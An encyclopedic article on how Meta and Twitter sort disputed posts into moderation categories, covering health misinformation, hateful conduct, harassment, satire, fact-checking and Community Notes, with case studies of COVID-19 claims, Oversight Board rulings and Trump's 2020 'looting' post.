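# Disputed categories in platform content moderation: health misinformation, political speech, satire and harassment

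## How platforms sort posts into categories, and what each category leads to

Content moderation means deciding which posts a social media platform will carry, show to fewer people or take down. The large platforms do this under written policies, each covering one kind of harm. A person or an automated system has to decide which policy applies to a post before judging whether the post breaks the rules. That decision puts the post in a category, which determines the test applied to it, the available exceptions and the penalty. People often disagree about the category because one sentence can be a medical claim, a political attack and a joke at once.

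### Separate policies, separate tests

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, calls its rulebook the Community Standards. Meta's *Policies* page lists 25 sections, from violence and incitement to spam. Each section opens with a rationale, then lists what users may not post, and then lists what Meta will judge only with extra context, cover with a warning screen or show only to adults. Four kinds of rule matter most for disputed medical and political speech.

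Harmful health misinformation is a category for claims that are both false and dangerous. Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta removes such a claim only when public health authorities conclude that it is false and likely to contribute directly to imminent harm. For vaccines, the harm is that people refuse them. Meta publishes a list of vaccine claims that it removes on this ground, including that vaccines cause autism and that their ingredients are poisonous. During the pandemic, it kept a separate, longer list for COVID-19. Meta does not ban all misinformation because, it says, facts change and people exaggerate, joke and make honest mistakes, which would make such a ban unenforceable. Most false posts therefore stay up, though Meta may label them or show them to fewer people.

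Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy defines hateful conduct, which Meta called hate speech until 2025, as a direct attack on people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sex. Criticism of a religion's beliefs or of an immigration policy normally falls outside the category because it doesn't target people.

Bullying and harassment covers attacks on an identifiable person, and how a platform treats them depends almost entirely on who that person is. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy has four tiers of protection. Private individuals under 18 get the most and adult public figures the least. Public figures include state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers and people who get substantial news coverage. Meta removes only severe attacks on them and some milder ones that tag them directly. An accusation of crime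 is enough on its own to break the policy only when the target is a private minor.

Meta's election rules are part of its misinformation policy. They cover false statements about when, where and how to vote, who may vote, whether a vote will count and whether a candidate is running, but not lies about a candidate's record.

### Outcomes and exceptions

Removal is the most severe penalty for a post, and it usually affects the account too, because Meta may record a strike. Meta's *Restricting accounts* page lists the penalties for most violations on Facebook. The first strike brings a warning, and strikes two to six bring temporary limits on features such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting anything for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and any later ones for 30. Users who keep breaking the rules after that lose the account. Strikes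 expire after a year, and most violations in posts more than 90 days old bring no strike, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes a short lesson that many first-time offenders can complete to erase the strike.

Short of removal, a platform can demote a post, which means showing it to fewer people, or put a label on it. Labels differ a good deal. In a request for advice on COVID-19 policy, Meta (2022) distinguished a fact-checker's label, which gives a verdict on the post, from a neutral label that only links to official information and implies nothing about whether the post is true. And a platform can do nothing, either because the post breaks no rule or because an exception applies. Meta has three main exceptions:

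- Satire: a post may stay up if it mocks or criticises the very thing in it that breaks the rule.
- Condemning or raising awareness: users may repeat an attack in order to condemn it or report on it, if that intention is clear.
- Newsworthiness: Meta may keep a rule-breaking post up if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm.

Meta makes a public-interest exception for newsworthy content, and YouTube has a similar exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. Meta uses its exception very rarely. Its *Our approach to newsworthy content* reports 44 such decisions worldwide in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians, compared with 69 in the year to June 2023. Six of the 44 applied to something broader than a single post, such as a phrase. Posts allowed under the exception may still be restricted. When Colombian media shared a video of alleged police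 brutality with a slur audible in the background, Meta allowed it but put it behind a warning screen and limited it to adults because the footage was also graphic.

### Fact-check ratings and Community Notes

Meta's fact-checking programme sorts posts into categories with different penalties. Outside the United States, independent organisations review posts and choose a rating for each. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines six ratings, including "true". "False" is for content with no basis in fact, and "altered" is for misleadingly edited or synthetic media. "Partly false" covers posts with some factual errors or a mix of true and false claims. "Missing context" is for posts that imply something false without stating it. "Satire" is for criticism through irony, exaggeration or absurdity that a reasonable user would not immediately recognise as satire.

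Fact-checkers choose a post's rating, and Meta sets the consequence. Meta's *How fact-checking works* states that a rating of false or altered brings a notice and a dramatic cut in the post's reach, while partly false brings a notice and a smaller cut. Missing context brings a notice but generally no demotion in the feed. Satire brings neither, although on Facebook the fact-checker's article appears with the post. The author of an absurd claim therefore avoids nearly all of these consequences if the fact-checker takes it as a joke rather than literally. Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, repeatedly posting false or altered material pushes all of an account's posts lower in the feed for 90 days, and pages lose the ability to advertise and earn money. These penalties are separate from strikes. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* excludes opinion and politicians' statements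 from fact-checking, though an opinion built on false information may still get a rating.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta began testing a replacement, Community Notes, that March, and three weeks later it published the first notes and shut the programme down, according to an AFP report in the Buenos Aires Times, *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta's *Community Notes* page explains the method, which follows that of X, formerly Twitter. A volunteer writes up to 500 characters of context with a link to a source, and the note appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. A note carries no rating and does not affect the post's reach or the author's account. For an American audience, then, the distinction between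 "false" and "satire" no longer determines whether a post is penalised, but the rules on removing harmful health misinformation remain in force.

Volunteers probably don't correct the same posts that fact-checkers did. Meta reports 1.4 million American contributors and twice as many notes a day as there used to be fact-checks. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. The comparable figure for X was 20.5 percent. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines. Both sets of numbers can be right, since volunteers may write more corrections but on different posts, and AFP is only one fact-checker. For health claims, though, Mantzarlis's figure is more informative.

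On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. The public cannot see the notes during the test. Fact-checking continues in those countries, but Meta says it will move away from fact-checkers there once it is confident in the product. Nothing has changed in other countries outside the United States.

### One joke under several policies

Suppose a user writes on Facebook, "Free poison with every jab this week, courtesy of Health Minister Smith. Bring the kids!" The minister is a national official and the vaccine is an ordinary childhood one. The table shows the likely result if the post is placed in each category.

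| Category | What the decision turns on | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful health misinformation | Do health authorities call the claim false and likely to make people refuse vaccines? | Removal, usually with a strike |
| Hateful conduct | Does the post attack people for a protected characteristic? | Stays up |
| Bullying and harassment | How much protection does this target get? | Stays up, because the target is an adult public figure |
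| Election rules | Does the post mislead people about voting? | Stays up |
| Fact-check: false (outside the US) | Does the claim have no basis in fact? | Notice and sharp demotion |
| Fact-check: satire (outside the US) | Is this criticism through a joke that users might miss? | Full reach, with an article attached |
| Community note (US) | Do contributors who usually disagree find a note helpful? | Possibly a note; reach unchanged |

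Small changes in wording would move the post from one row to another. If the joke tied the poisoning to the minister's religion, it could count as accusing someone of a violent crime because of a protected characteristic, which Meta puts in the more serious of its two tiers of hateful conduct. If the joke warned that voters would catch a disease at the polling station, the election rules would apply.

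The first row is the hard case. Meta's examples of vaccine claims to remove include "Sure, you can take vaccines, if you don't mind putting poison in your body." That sentence is sarcastic too, so a sarcastic tone is evidently no defence. The satire exception might be, but Meta prints it at the end of the hateful conduct policy, which this joke does not break, rather than beside the list of vaccine claims, which the joke probably falls under. The author could still invoke the exception, because its wording is broad enough to cover any of the Community Standards. Meta requires satire to mock the offending element or attribute it to someone else. A post mocking people who believe the minister is a poisoner would therefore qualify, but one that mocks the minister and presents the claim about poison as the author's own probably would not.

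### Who can set or change a category

An automated system usually checks posts first. Meta's *How review teams work* describes software that removes a large amount of material, often before anyone has seen it, and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Meta says the software may also act, or decline to act, on a user's report without human review.

Software is taking over more of the work. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, says that Meta has already handed roughly half of human review requests to large language models. Meta aims to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The company says that in its tests these models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Those averages may not hold for the unusual posts that most disputes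 over categories concern. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get wrong decisions fixed.

Human reviewers work through a queue of posts, deciding whether each one breaks the rules and, if so, marking which policy it breaks. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says these marks then train the automated systems. If reviewers repeatedly put one kind of joke in the wrong category, the systems can learn the same mistake. Reviewers cannot rewrite a policy or grant the newsworthiness exception themselves, so they escalate the post to specialist staff.

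If the author appeals, another reviewer can restore the post, and Meta then cancels the strike. The reviewer can also keep the post down but assign it a violation of a different policy, under the procedure described in Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide*. Since 2023, users have been able to explain in the appeal why an exception such as satire should apply. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024 alone, a volume that may limit the attention each explanation gets.

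Specialists on Meta's Global Operations and Content Policy teams see far fewer posts than reviewers do, and have more context and discretion. They can restore a post that a reviewer removed or remove one that a reviewer left up. In the Oversight Board case *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), Meta first left the documentary up. After escalation, the policy team removed it because the child victims were identifiable, and refused to apply the newsworthiness exception. A majority of the Board agreed that the post broke the rule but held that Meta should have allowed it under the exception.

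Policy staff can also reclassify every post of a given type by changing the rules. When Meta renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct", it dropped an explicit ban on describing women as household objects. The chief executive can end a whole programme, as Zuckerberg did with fact-checking in the United States. Under Meta's stated rules, the company does not alter a fact-checker's rating while the programme runs.

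The Oversight Board sits outside Meta's own hierarchy. Meta funds it through a trust, which raises fair questions about its independence, although it regularly rules against the company. The Board chooses its cases from user appeals and Meta's referrals, and its decision to take a case can matter as much as its ruling. In the Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024), a user had reported a post three times under the policy on violence and incitement. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it, and the post stayed up for nearly two years. Meta examined the post only when the Board took the case, then decided that it was bullying and harassment and removed it.

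Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations, and it acts on the rulings faster. In a 2021 case about a meme on the Armenian genocide, Facebook restored the post immediately, as Android Central's *Facebook to consider satirical content when judging hate speech violations* reported. The Board had also recommended letting users say in an appeal that a post was satire. Meta did not add this option to Facebook until August 2023 or to Instagram until that November.

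Meta can also ask the Board for a non-binding policy advisory opinion, and it did so before taking Community Notes abroad. In March 2026 the Board advised Meta to leave out or delay countries with repressive governments, armed conflict, approaching elections or a history of organised disinformation, rather than halt the expansion (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Six months later Meta started testing Community Notes in Latin America. The International Fact-Checking Network named Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela as the kind of countries the Board had warned about (Engadget, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*).

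Courts and regulators apply the law, not Meta's Community Standards. A court can find a post unlawful and order Meta to take it down, whatever category Meta had put it in, and users in the European Union can ask Meta directly to remove posts that break their country's hate speech laws. EU law also requires a platform that restricts a post to send the user a statement of reasons naming the ground, so the platform has to put the category in writing. EU regulators mainly oversee a platform's moderation system as a whole. Since July 2025 the EU's code of conduct on disinformation has been part of its Digital Services Act, and signatories, including Facebook and Instagram, face a yearly audit of their compliance with their commitments. The audit may change how Meta handles posts in general, but it doesn't decide the category of individual posts.

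## COVID-19 claims on Facebook, 2020–2023

Before 2020 Facebook generally removed false medical claims only when local experts warned that a particular post could lead to physical harm. In a 2022 request to the Oversight Board, Meta, as the company was renamed in October 2021, said that before the pandemic it had never applied this rule to whole types of claim worldwide. The closest precedents were local and temporary. In June 2019 it removed misinformation about the polio vaccine in Pakistan after a string of deadly attacks on vaccinators, and that December it began removing nine vaccine hoaxes in Samoa during a measles outbreak. On 28 January 2020 Facebook adopted a policy that allowed it to remove a claim worldwide. It began to use the policy two days later, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

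### How a claim got on the list, and off it

Facebook treated a COVID-19 claim as harmful health misinformation only if it was false and likely to lead to imminent physical harm. Harm included catching or spreading the disease and refusing a vaccine. The policy applied only during a public health emergency, normally one declared by the WHO. Facebook left both judgements to health authorities, mainly the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

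The Oversight Board's April 2023 advisory opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, described how Meta consulted a health authority about such claims, drawing partly on samples of their correspondence. Meta found many of the claims by monitoring its own platforms, then asked the authority about them. In one exchange, it asked whether the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks was false and whether it could lead people to refuse the vaccine. The authority replied that there was no evidence of vaccines causing heart attacks. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in teenage boys and young men. It concluded that unfounded fear of heart attacks could lead people to refuse the vaccine.

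The policy requires a claim to be false and *likely* to cause harm, and that answer falls a little short on both counts. "No evidence" is a weaker finding than "false", particularly for a new vaccine. Meta also asked whether the claim *could* lead people to refuse the vaccine, and a health authority will nearly always agree that a frightening rumour could put some people off.

By 2022 Meta's Help Center listed about 80 claims. They included denials that COVID-19 existed or was serious, false statements about how it spread, guaranteed cures, claims that discouraged people from using masks, tests or vaccines, and claims about hospitals, such as that they killed patients to sell their organs. Some entries were very specific, such as the claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G phone equipment. Others were broad, including one that covered any claim that distancing does not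 help prevent the spread of COVID-19, which could apply to a scientist's doubts as easily as to a hoax.

Once a claim was on the list, a reviewer or a piece of software decided only whether a post made the claim and whether an exception applied, without having to assess the harm of the individual post. Meta allowed political statements such as "COVID mandates don't work", questions and speculation, and obvious jokes (its example was that only Brad Pitt's blood can cure COVID, followed by two laughing emojis). It also allowed personal stories that named the person concerned and made no general claim, so "My sister Ana had a stroke after her vaccine" would have been allowed, while "the vaccine causes strokes" probably would not.

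Software and reviewers had to make these distinctions quickly. Meta trained its classifiers, the programs that detect likely violations, in 19 languages, but gave human reviewers their detailed guidelines only in English. Facebook also failed to remove many listed claims. Earthley, a wellness company, promoted an elderberry elixir against the virus early in the pandemic. PolitiFact reported in March 2021 that, nearly a year later, the company was still posting false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines on its page, sometimes misspelling "vaccine" to avoid detection.

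Meta's process for removing claims from the list was less orderly. It had no timetable for reviewing old entries and no procedure for outsiders to challenge them. The Help Center page did not record changes, so users could not tell when Meta had added, reworded or dropped a claim. Meta told the Board that it had changed its position on at least two claims, one about the death rate of COVID-19 and the other about the origin of the virus.

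### The claim that the virus was man-made

According to Meta, theories about the origin of the virus made up a significant amount of the new misinformation it saw in January 2020. Facebook did not at first treat them as harmful health misinformation. In March 2020, the company's head of global affairs gave them as his example of claims that "don't directly result in physical harm" (Clegg, 2020, *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps*). Facebook removed false cures but sent origin theories to fact-checkers.

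On 8 February 2021 Facebook announced that it would remove posts claiming that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured", instead of reducing their reach. The announcement appeared in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a running notice that Facebook's vice president for integrity had started in April 2020. The claim was one of several that Facebook added to its removal list after consulting the WHO and other health organisations. The other three examples in the announcement were about vaccines: that they don't work, that catching the disease is safer than getting vaccinated, and that they are toxic or cause autism. Facebook could also remove pages, groups and accounts that kept sharing listed claims.

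Facebook reversed the decision on 26 May 2021, after 107 days. It explained in one sentence that it would no longer remove the claim, in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19 and after consulting public health experts. On the same day, President Biden, who had ordered aides to find the origin, said that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, according to Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man-made* (2021).

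Taking the claim off the list returned it to the category it had been in a year earlier, where fact-checkers could still review it. Facebook was not saying that the claim was true.

#### Man-made virus and laboratory leak

Facebook announced a ban on claims that the virus was "man-made or manufactured", though people often describe this episode as a ban on the lab-leak theory. That theory holds that the virus first reached people through an accident at a research laboratory. In one version, scientists had built or altered the virus before it escaped. In another, they were only studying a natural virus they had collected from animals. The published wording covered only the first version, so a post saying that a laboratory worker had caught a wild bat virus should have stayed up, though fact-checkers could have rated it.

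It is less clear whether reviewers kept to that line. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021), published in Fortune, describes a ban on claims that the virus "was created in a lab", which is close to the official wording. *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a staff report from the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, quotes an internal Facebook email with a broader description, according to which the company had started removing the "Wuhan lab leak theory" in February 2021, partly because of tense conversations with the Biden administration.

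That may have been shorthand, or Facebook may have enforced the rule beyond its written scope. Outsiders had no good way to check, because Meta's quarterly enforcement reports had no figures for misinformation. Some over-enforcement seems likely, because the two versions of the theory use almost the same words and a post that just says "it came from the lab" could mean either.

#### Could a claim about origins cause imminent harm?

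Even if health authorities had been certain that the virus was not man-made, the claim that it was would have belonged on the list only if it was likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and it is hard to see how it would.

Health experts had advised Facebook to look for five kinds of false claim: those about cures, those about prevention, those meant to discourage treatment, those about access to care, and those about the location or severity of an outbreak. Each can lead directly to harm, because a person who believes the claim may do something dangerous or skip a protective measure. Theories about the virus's origin are not among the five, and someone who thinks a laboratory built the virus has no less reason to wear a mask, and perhaps more.

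Like the man-made theory, the claim that 5G technology causes COVID-19 is about where the disease comes from, but it remained on Meta's list of claims to remove. Someone who believes that phone masts cause the illness has no reason to keep away from an infected neighbour, while someone who believes the virus was man-made still thinks it passes between people.

One argument for the ban is that people who believe scientists made the virus may distrust the scientists who made the vaccine, and the policy counts vaccine refusal as harm. The timing is consistent with this, because Facebook added the claim along with a batch of vaccine claims. But the argument requires a belief about one laboratory to turn into distrust of scientists in general, and that distrust to lead to refusal, which is difficult to reconcile with the word "directly". The same reasoning would cover almost any attack on a health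 agency or a drug company, and Meta expressly allowed people to say that vaccine companies just want to line their wallets.

Another possible harm is violence or abuse against people of Asian descent. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a US non-profit organisation, raised the scapegoating of Asian Americans when the Board later asked for comments. Facebook's hate speech rules were already better suited to this harm. Under them, Facebook removed claims that people with a protected characteristic were responsible for the existence of COVID-19, according to Inquirer's *AI and fact-checking*. Whatever investigators eventually found about the virus, Facebook could remove a post blaming Chinese people as a group under that rule, but not one blaming a laboratory, and the distinction seems right.

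Facebook did not explain in February or May what physical harm the claim would cause. The reason it gave for dropping the ban concerned only whether the claim was false. Nothing relevant to the harm test had obviously changed since March 2020, when Facebook itself had treated origin theories as failing that test. The claim probably never belonged on the list, and Facebook would have avoided the reversal in May if it had seriously tried to apply the harm test in February.

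### The French post about hydroxychloroquine

Eleven days before Facebook announced the man-made ban, the Oversight Board criticised the company for applying the same harm test too loosely. In October 2020 a user had posted a video and text in French in a public Facebook group about COVID-19 with more than 500,000 members. The user alleged a scandal at the French medicines regulator, the Agence Nationale de Sécurité du Médicament. The agency had refused to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, combined with the antibiotic azithromycin as a COVID-19 treatment, but had authorised remdesivir.

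The user called the combination "Raoult's cure", after Didier Raoult, a professor of microbiology in Marseille, and said it was saving lives elsewhere. The user asked what society had to lose by letting doctors prescribe a "harmless drug" in an emergency when the first symptoms appeared. The post received about 50,000 views, and 500 to 600 people shared it.

Facebook removed a post about a claimed COVID-19 cure, then itself referred the case to the Oversight Board because it found the conflict between free expression and safety difficult. The Board's *Claimed COVID cure* presents both sides of that conflict.

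Facebook argued that the post was false because it said a cure existed, when the WHO and other health authorities said none did. It also argued that the post could cause harm. Experts had told the company that people who believe in a cure may ignore precautions or try to treat themselves, and Facebook cited the death of someone who had swallowed a chemical used in aquariums because of COVID-19 misinformation. The complaint about the regulator did not change this reasoning, because the claim of a cure was still false and was visible to a very large group of people at risk of infection.

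The Board objected that Facebook had shown a general danger from false cures but only assumed that this post posed it. The Board did not say that the drugs worked. Facebook's own rule required extra context before a removal. In the Board's view, this context included the speaker's status and credibility, the post's reach and exact words, and whether readers could get the treatment. The drugs required a prescription in France, and the regulator had refused to approve the combination for COVID-19. The user had not told anyone to buy or take the drugs without seeing a doctor.

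The Board thought the user wanted the agency to change its policy, so it treated the post as criticism of a government body on a matter of public concern. International human rights standards strongly protect such criticism, even when the critic holds a minority view. The Board added that Facebook had not explained why it needed to remove the post instead of labeling it or limiting its audience. It also found the rule too vague. Facebook had never defined "misinformation", and it had said in one announcement that it would remove posts that "could contribute" to imminent harm, although the rule covered only posts that contribute to it.

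On 28 January 2021 the Board overturned the removal, and Facebook restored the post immediately. Facebook also committed to reviewing identical posts in a similar context and acting on them if it was technically able to, according to its *Oversight Board Selects Case on Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin and COVID-19* (2020).

Facebook did not accept the Board's reasoning. In its reply, which appears in Meta's *Case on Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin and COVID‑19*, it argued that French prescription rules should not decide the matter because French readers live all over the world and medicines cross borders. It also argued that the harm did not depend on anyone obtaining the drug. Health authorities had told the company that people who think a cure exists are less likely to keep their distance or wear a mask. Because the virus spreads exponentially, Facebook said, one careless person can infect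 thousands of others within days. It agreed that it should use milder measures where harm was possible but not imminent, but it denied that this was such a case and took no further action on the Board's recommendation.

Facebook has the stronger argument about borders. The Board acknowledged that the group might have French-speaking members abroad, but faulted Facebook for not saying what risk they faced. The point about masks is weaker for this post than for most posts about cures, because the user complained that the state was withholding the cure, and a reader in France who believes that has little reason to feel safe. Most of the 800 or 900 people who reacted chose "angry", which fits this reading, but this is weak evidence, and angry people can also be careless.

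The deeper disagreement was that Facebook considered the effect of leaving up posts claiming a cure all over the world, while the Board considered the effect of this one post. Facebook has good reason to use a list, because a company that handles millions of posts cannot look up local prescription law for each of them. But a reviewer working from a list will treat a petition to a regulator the same way as an advertisement for a miracle drug.

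The Board left open the hard question of whether one false statement justifies removing a whole post that is mainly about government policy. Meta's exception for political statements does not settle it. "The agency is corrupt" is political and could stay up, but "The agency is corrupt because it is hiding the cure" is both political and medical, and it is unclear from the exception which part determines the category.

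In August 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's decision to leave up a post by a Brazilian state medical council, which had written that lockdowns were ineffective, breached constitutional rights and were opposed by the WHO. A medical council is a more credible speaker than an ordinary user, which by the Board's own factors should make a false claim more dangerous. But the Board found no imminent harm, because health authorities did not recommend lockdowns unconditionally and the council supported other precautions, including distancing. The Board still criticised Facebook for adding no context to a post that might damage trust in public health information, and wanted it to send similar posts to fact-checkers.

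### The 2023 advisory opinion

In June 2022 Meta asked the Board whether it should keep removing COVID-19 misinformation. The alternatives were to reduce the reach of such posts temporarily, leave them to fact-checkers, or attach labels pointing to official information. Meta said it was reconsidering because reliable information was now easy to find, vaccines and a milder variant had made the disease less deadly, and some health authorities were saying that the emergency phase was ending in their regions.

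Those reasons applied much better to rich countries than to poor ones. Meta noted that 80 percent of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 13 percent in low-income countries. It still pressed for a single global policy, arguing that different rules for different countries would confuse users and lead to more mistakes, because posts cross borders and the same reviewers often cover several countries.

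The Board answered in April 2023 that Meta should keep removing the 80 listed claims for as long as the WHO's declaration lasted, and start reviewing each of them in the meantime.

#### How much Meta had removed

The Oversight Board reported that Meta removed 27 million posts from Facebook and Instagram under its COVID-19 rules between March 2020 and July 2022, and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. Nearly half of the removals came by October 2020. Facebook had taken down about 12 million posts by then, and it extended the rules to false vaccine claims that December, according to KFF Health News' *Facebook To Tackle False Vaccine Claims Already Flooding Platform*.

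Meta restored about one in twenty of the posts it removed. The true number of wrongful removals could be much higher, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity and many users presumably never appealed.

The amount of misinformation that remained is also hard to determine. Meta had no overall estimate, partly because its own definition kept changing. Over three weeks of March 2022 in the United States, it found that COVID-19 posts made up 1 to 2 percent of views of Facebook posts. About 0.1 percent of those COVID-19 views were of posts that broke the rules, or one or two in every 100,000 of all Facebook post views. Because Meta was removing posts at the time, this very low figure does not show whether removal was working or whether there was little left to remove.

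#### Claims that nobody had rechecked

The Board asked Meta whether it had re-examined the 80 claims in light of the changes Meta described. Meta replied that it had no information to suggest that any of them had stopped being false or harmful. But it had not asked the health authorities again, or consulted other experts on the individual claims or the policy as a whole. Meta said it had turned to the Board instead to avoid delaying the request.

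Meta had no new evidence because it had not looked for any, and the Oversight Board would not recommend a change without that research. The Board feared that recommending one without it could hurt the people most at risk, such as the old, the poor and those with weak immune systems. It proposed instead that Meta review the claims at fixed intervals with a wider group of experts, including dissenters, and publish the results. It also wanted Meta to explain how each group of claims leads to imminent harm, which Meta had not done for the claim that the virus was man-made.

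#### The disagreement on the Board

The Board's members disagreed. They called the opinion a "careful compromise" and warned that it might not represent the personal view of every member, but gave no names or vote count. The disagreement seems to have been over how to respond to Meta's insistence on one global policy. Rules that varied by country would have let the Board end removals where the emergency had faded and keep them elsewhere. Instead, it needed one answer for both the United States and Papua New Guinea, where under 5 percent of people had completed their first course of vaccination. The Board complained that Meta had frustrated its efforts to reconcile the competing views.

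Outside opinion was just as divided. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that Meta could not reliably separate fact from opinion and personal experience at this scale, and so would remove speech it should allow. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, thought a single global policy should err on the side of caution because many countries had less access to reliable health information. Of the 181 public comments, 164 came from Europe, the United States and Canada, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa or the Middle East and North Africa. The Board heard from people in Africa in separate discussions, but the written record contains little information about the places its caution was meant to protect.

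The Board also leaned towards removal because the alternatives had weaknesses. Fact-checkers never reviewed the vast majority of posts in their queue, and Meta did not let them rate politicians, who were among the prominent sources of false claims. Demoting a post might have little effect in a group that a user follows closely, because Facebook already ranks such posts highly.

Meta tested its neutral COVID-19 labels by showing them without limit to a control group, while other users saw each label once every three days, once every 30 days, or never. Showing fewer labels, or none, produced no statistically significant rise in misinformation. Users who saw each label once every 30 days were the most likely to click through to official information. In December 2022 Meta limited the labels to one of each type every 30 days, and it later dropped them entirely.

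### The rules after the emergency

On 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the Board published its opinion, the WHO ended the global emergency. Meta responded that June in an update to its *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* (policy advisory opinion). It refused to review the claims one by one because the Board had based that recommendation on the emergency, which had ended. Meta no longer removed COVID-19 claims on a large scale worldwide.

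Meta kept a smaller version of the policy for countries that still treated COVID-19 as a public health emergency. There it would remove the claims it was still seeing, but only on escalation, meaning when someone brought a post to its attention. It was consulting experts about which countries those were. This partly reversed its position of a year earlier. Meta still said automated enforcement country by country was impractical, but it now accepted that specialist staff could consider local conditions when reviewing individual posts.

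Meta's other answers were mixed. It agreed to tell users that "false" means false on the best evidence available when it last evaluated the policy, which would have suited the claim that the virus was man-made. It declined to say more about how each group of claims leads to harm, arguing that the Help Center already explained this. It promised to archive the claims it no longer enforced against, but did not commit to a full record of changes.

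The review of the 80 claims therefore never took place. The bans on them stopped applying worldwide because the emergency had ended, so Meta did not have to find that any of the claims was true or harmless. Meta had changed its rules on claims about the virus's origin and death rate earlier, because the facts were in doubt or the disease had evolved. The Board's opinion gives no example of a claim that Meta stopped removing because it failed the harm test.

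Meta's current *Misinformation* policy retains the two tests and the list of vaccine claims, which is now in a separate part from the emergency rules. In its 2023 response, Meta also described a rule against "miracle cures" that can cause serious injury or death and have no legitimate medical use. Its example was the claim that black salve, a corrosive ointment, cures cancer. Meta said it would remove such claims whether they concerned COVID-19 or any other disease. It leaves most other false health claims to fact-checkers or, in the United States, to Community Notes.

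Under these rules, the claim that scientists made the virus would normally stay up. The French post probably would too, because hydroxychloroquine has a legitimate use against malaria and should not count as a miracle cure. A French fact-checker could still rate the post false, and Meta would then label and demote it. The Board recommended a similar approach in January 2021 for posts whose potential harm is not imminent.

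## The same posts judged differently by Facebook and Twitter in 2020

In 2020 Facebook and Twitter often had to judge the same post within hours of each other, each under its own rules. In May they put a post by President Donald Trump in different categories. They agreed about a video he shared in August. In October they gave different penalties to another of his posts and chose different categories for a newspaper story about the son of his opponent, Joe Biden.

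Both companies gave politicians more leeway than other users. Facebook exempted politicians' statements from fact-checking and could leave up a rule-breaking post if it considered the post newsworthy. Twitter's public-interest exception allowed it to keep a rule-breaking tweet online behind a notice that readers had to click through. According to the criteria quoted in Truth or Fiction's *Twitter Adds ‘Glorifying Violence’ Label to Trump’s ‘Looting’ and ‘Shooting’ Tweet*, value as a public record counted in favour of keeping a tweet, while a call to action that could harm a particular person or group counted against it. Twitter had used the exception fewer than five times in 2018.

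### Looting and shooting, May 2020

On the night of 28-29 May 2020, during protests in Minneapolis over George Floyd's death in police custody, Trump posted the same message on Facebook and Twitter. He called the protesters "thugs" and wrote that the military was fully behind Minnesota's governor. He added that the government would take control if there was any difficulty, but "when the looting starts, the shooting starts."

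Twitter hid the tweet within hours behind a notice. *Glorifying violence* (Savov and Capel, 2020) reproduces the notice, which stated that the tweet broke the rules on glorifying violence but that keeping it accessible might be in the public's interest. Users could no longer like or retweet it. Twitter objected to the last line because of its history and because it might inspire violence. KQED reported that a Miami police chief had used the phrase in 1967. According to NDTV (2020), Twitter kept the tweet readable because it was relevant to matters of public importance, and the notice was Twitter's first on a tweet by a world leader. Twitter also hid the same words when the White House account posted them.

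Zuckerberg explained Facebook's decision about 16 hours after Twitter had acted, in a post covered by BuzzFeed News. He found the message divisive and inflammatory, and acknowledged its "troubling historical reference". But Facebook read it as "a warning about state action" because Trump had referred to the National Guard (quoted in TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Trump’s Minneapolis Shooting Post Did Not Violate Facebook’s Policies*). Facebook's rules on inciting violence allowed discussion of state use of force, and Zuckerberg thought people needed to know if their government was planning to use it.

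Although the outcomes differed, both companies thought the public should be able to read what the president had written. Twitter found a violation and then applied a public-interest exception, while Facebook relied on much the same consideration to decide that there was no violation.

Facebook also had fewer options. Zuckerberg said that Facebook had no policy like Twitter's on warning labels and would have taken the post down if it had broken the rules, according to NBC News' *Zuckerberg says he's 'struggling' with Trump's latest posts but leaving them up*. Calling the post incitement would therefore have meant deleting a sitting president's statement about the possible use of troops. That prospect probably had some influence on how Facebook's leaders read an ambiguous sentence.

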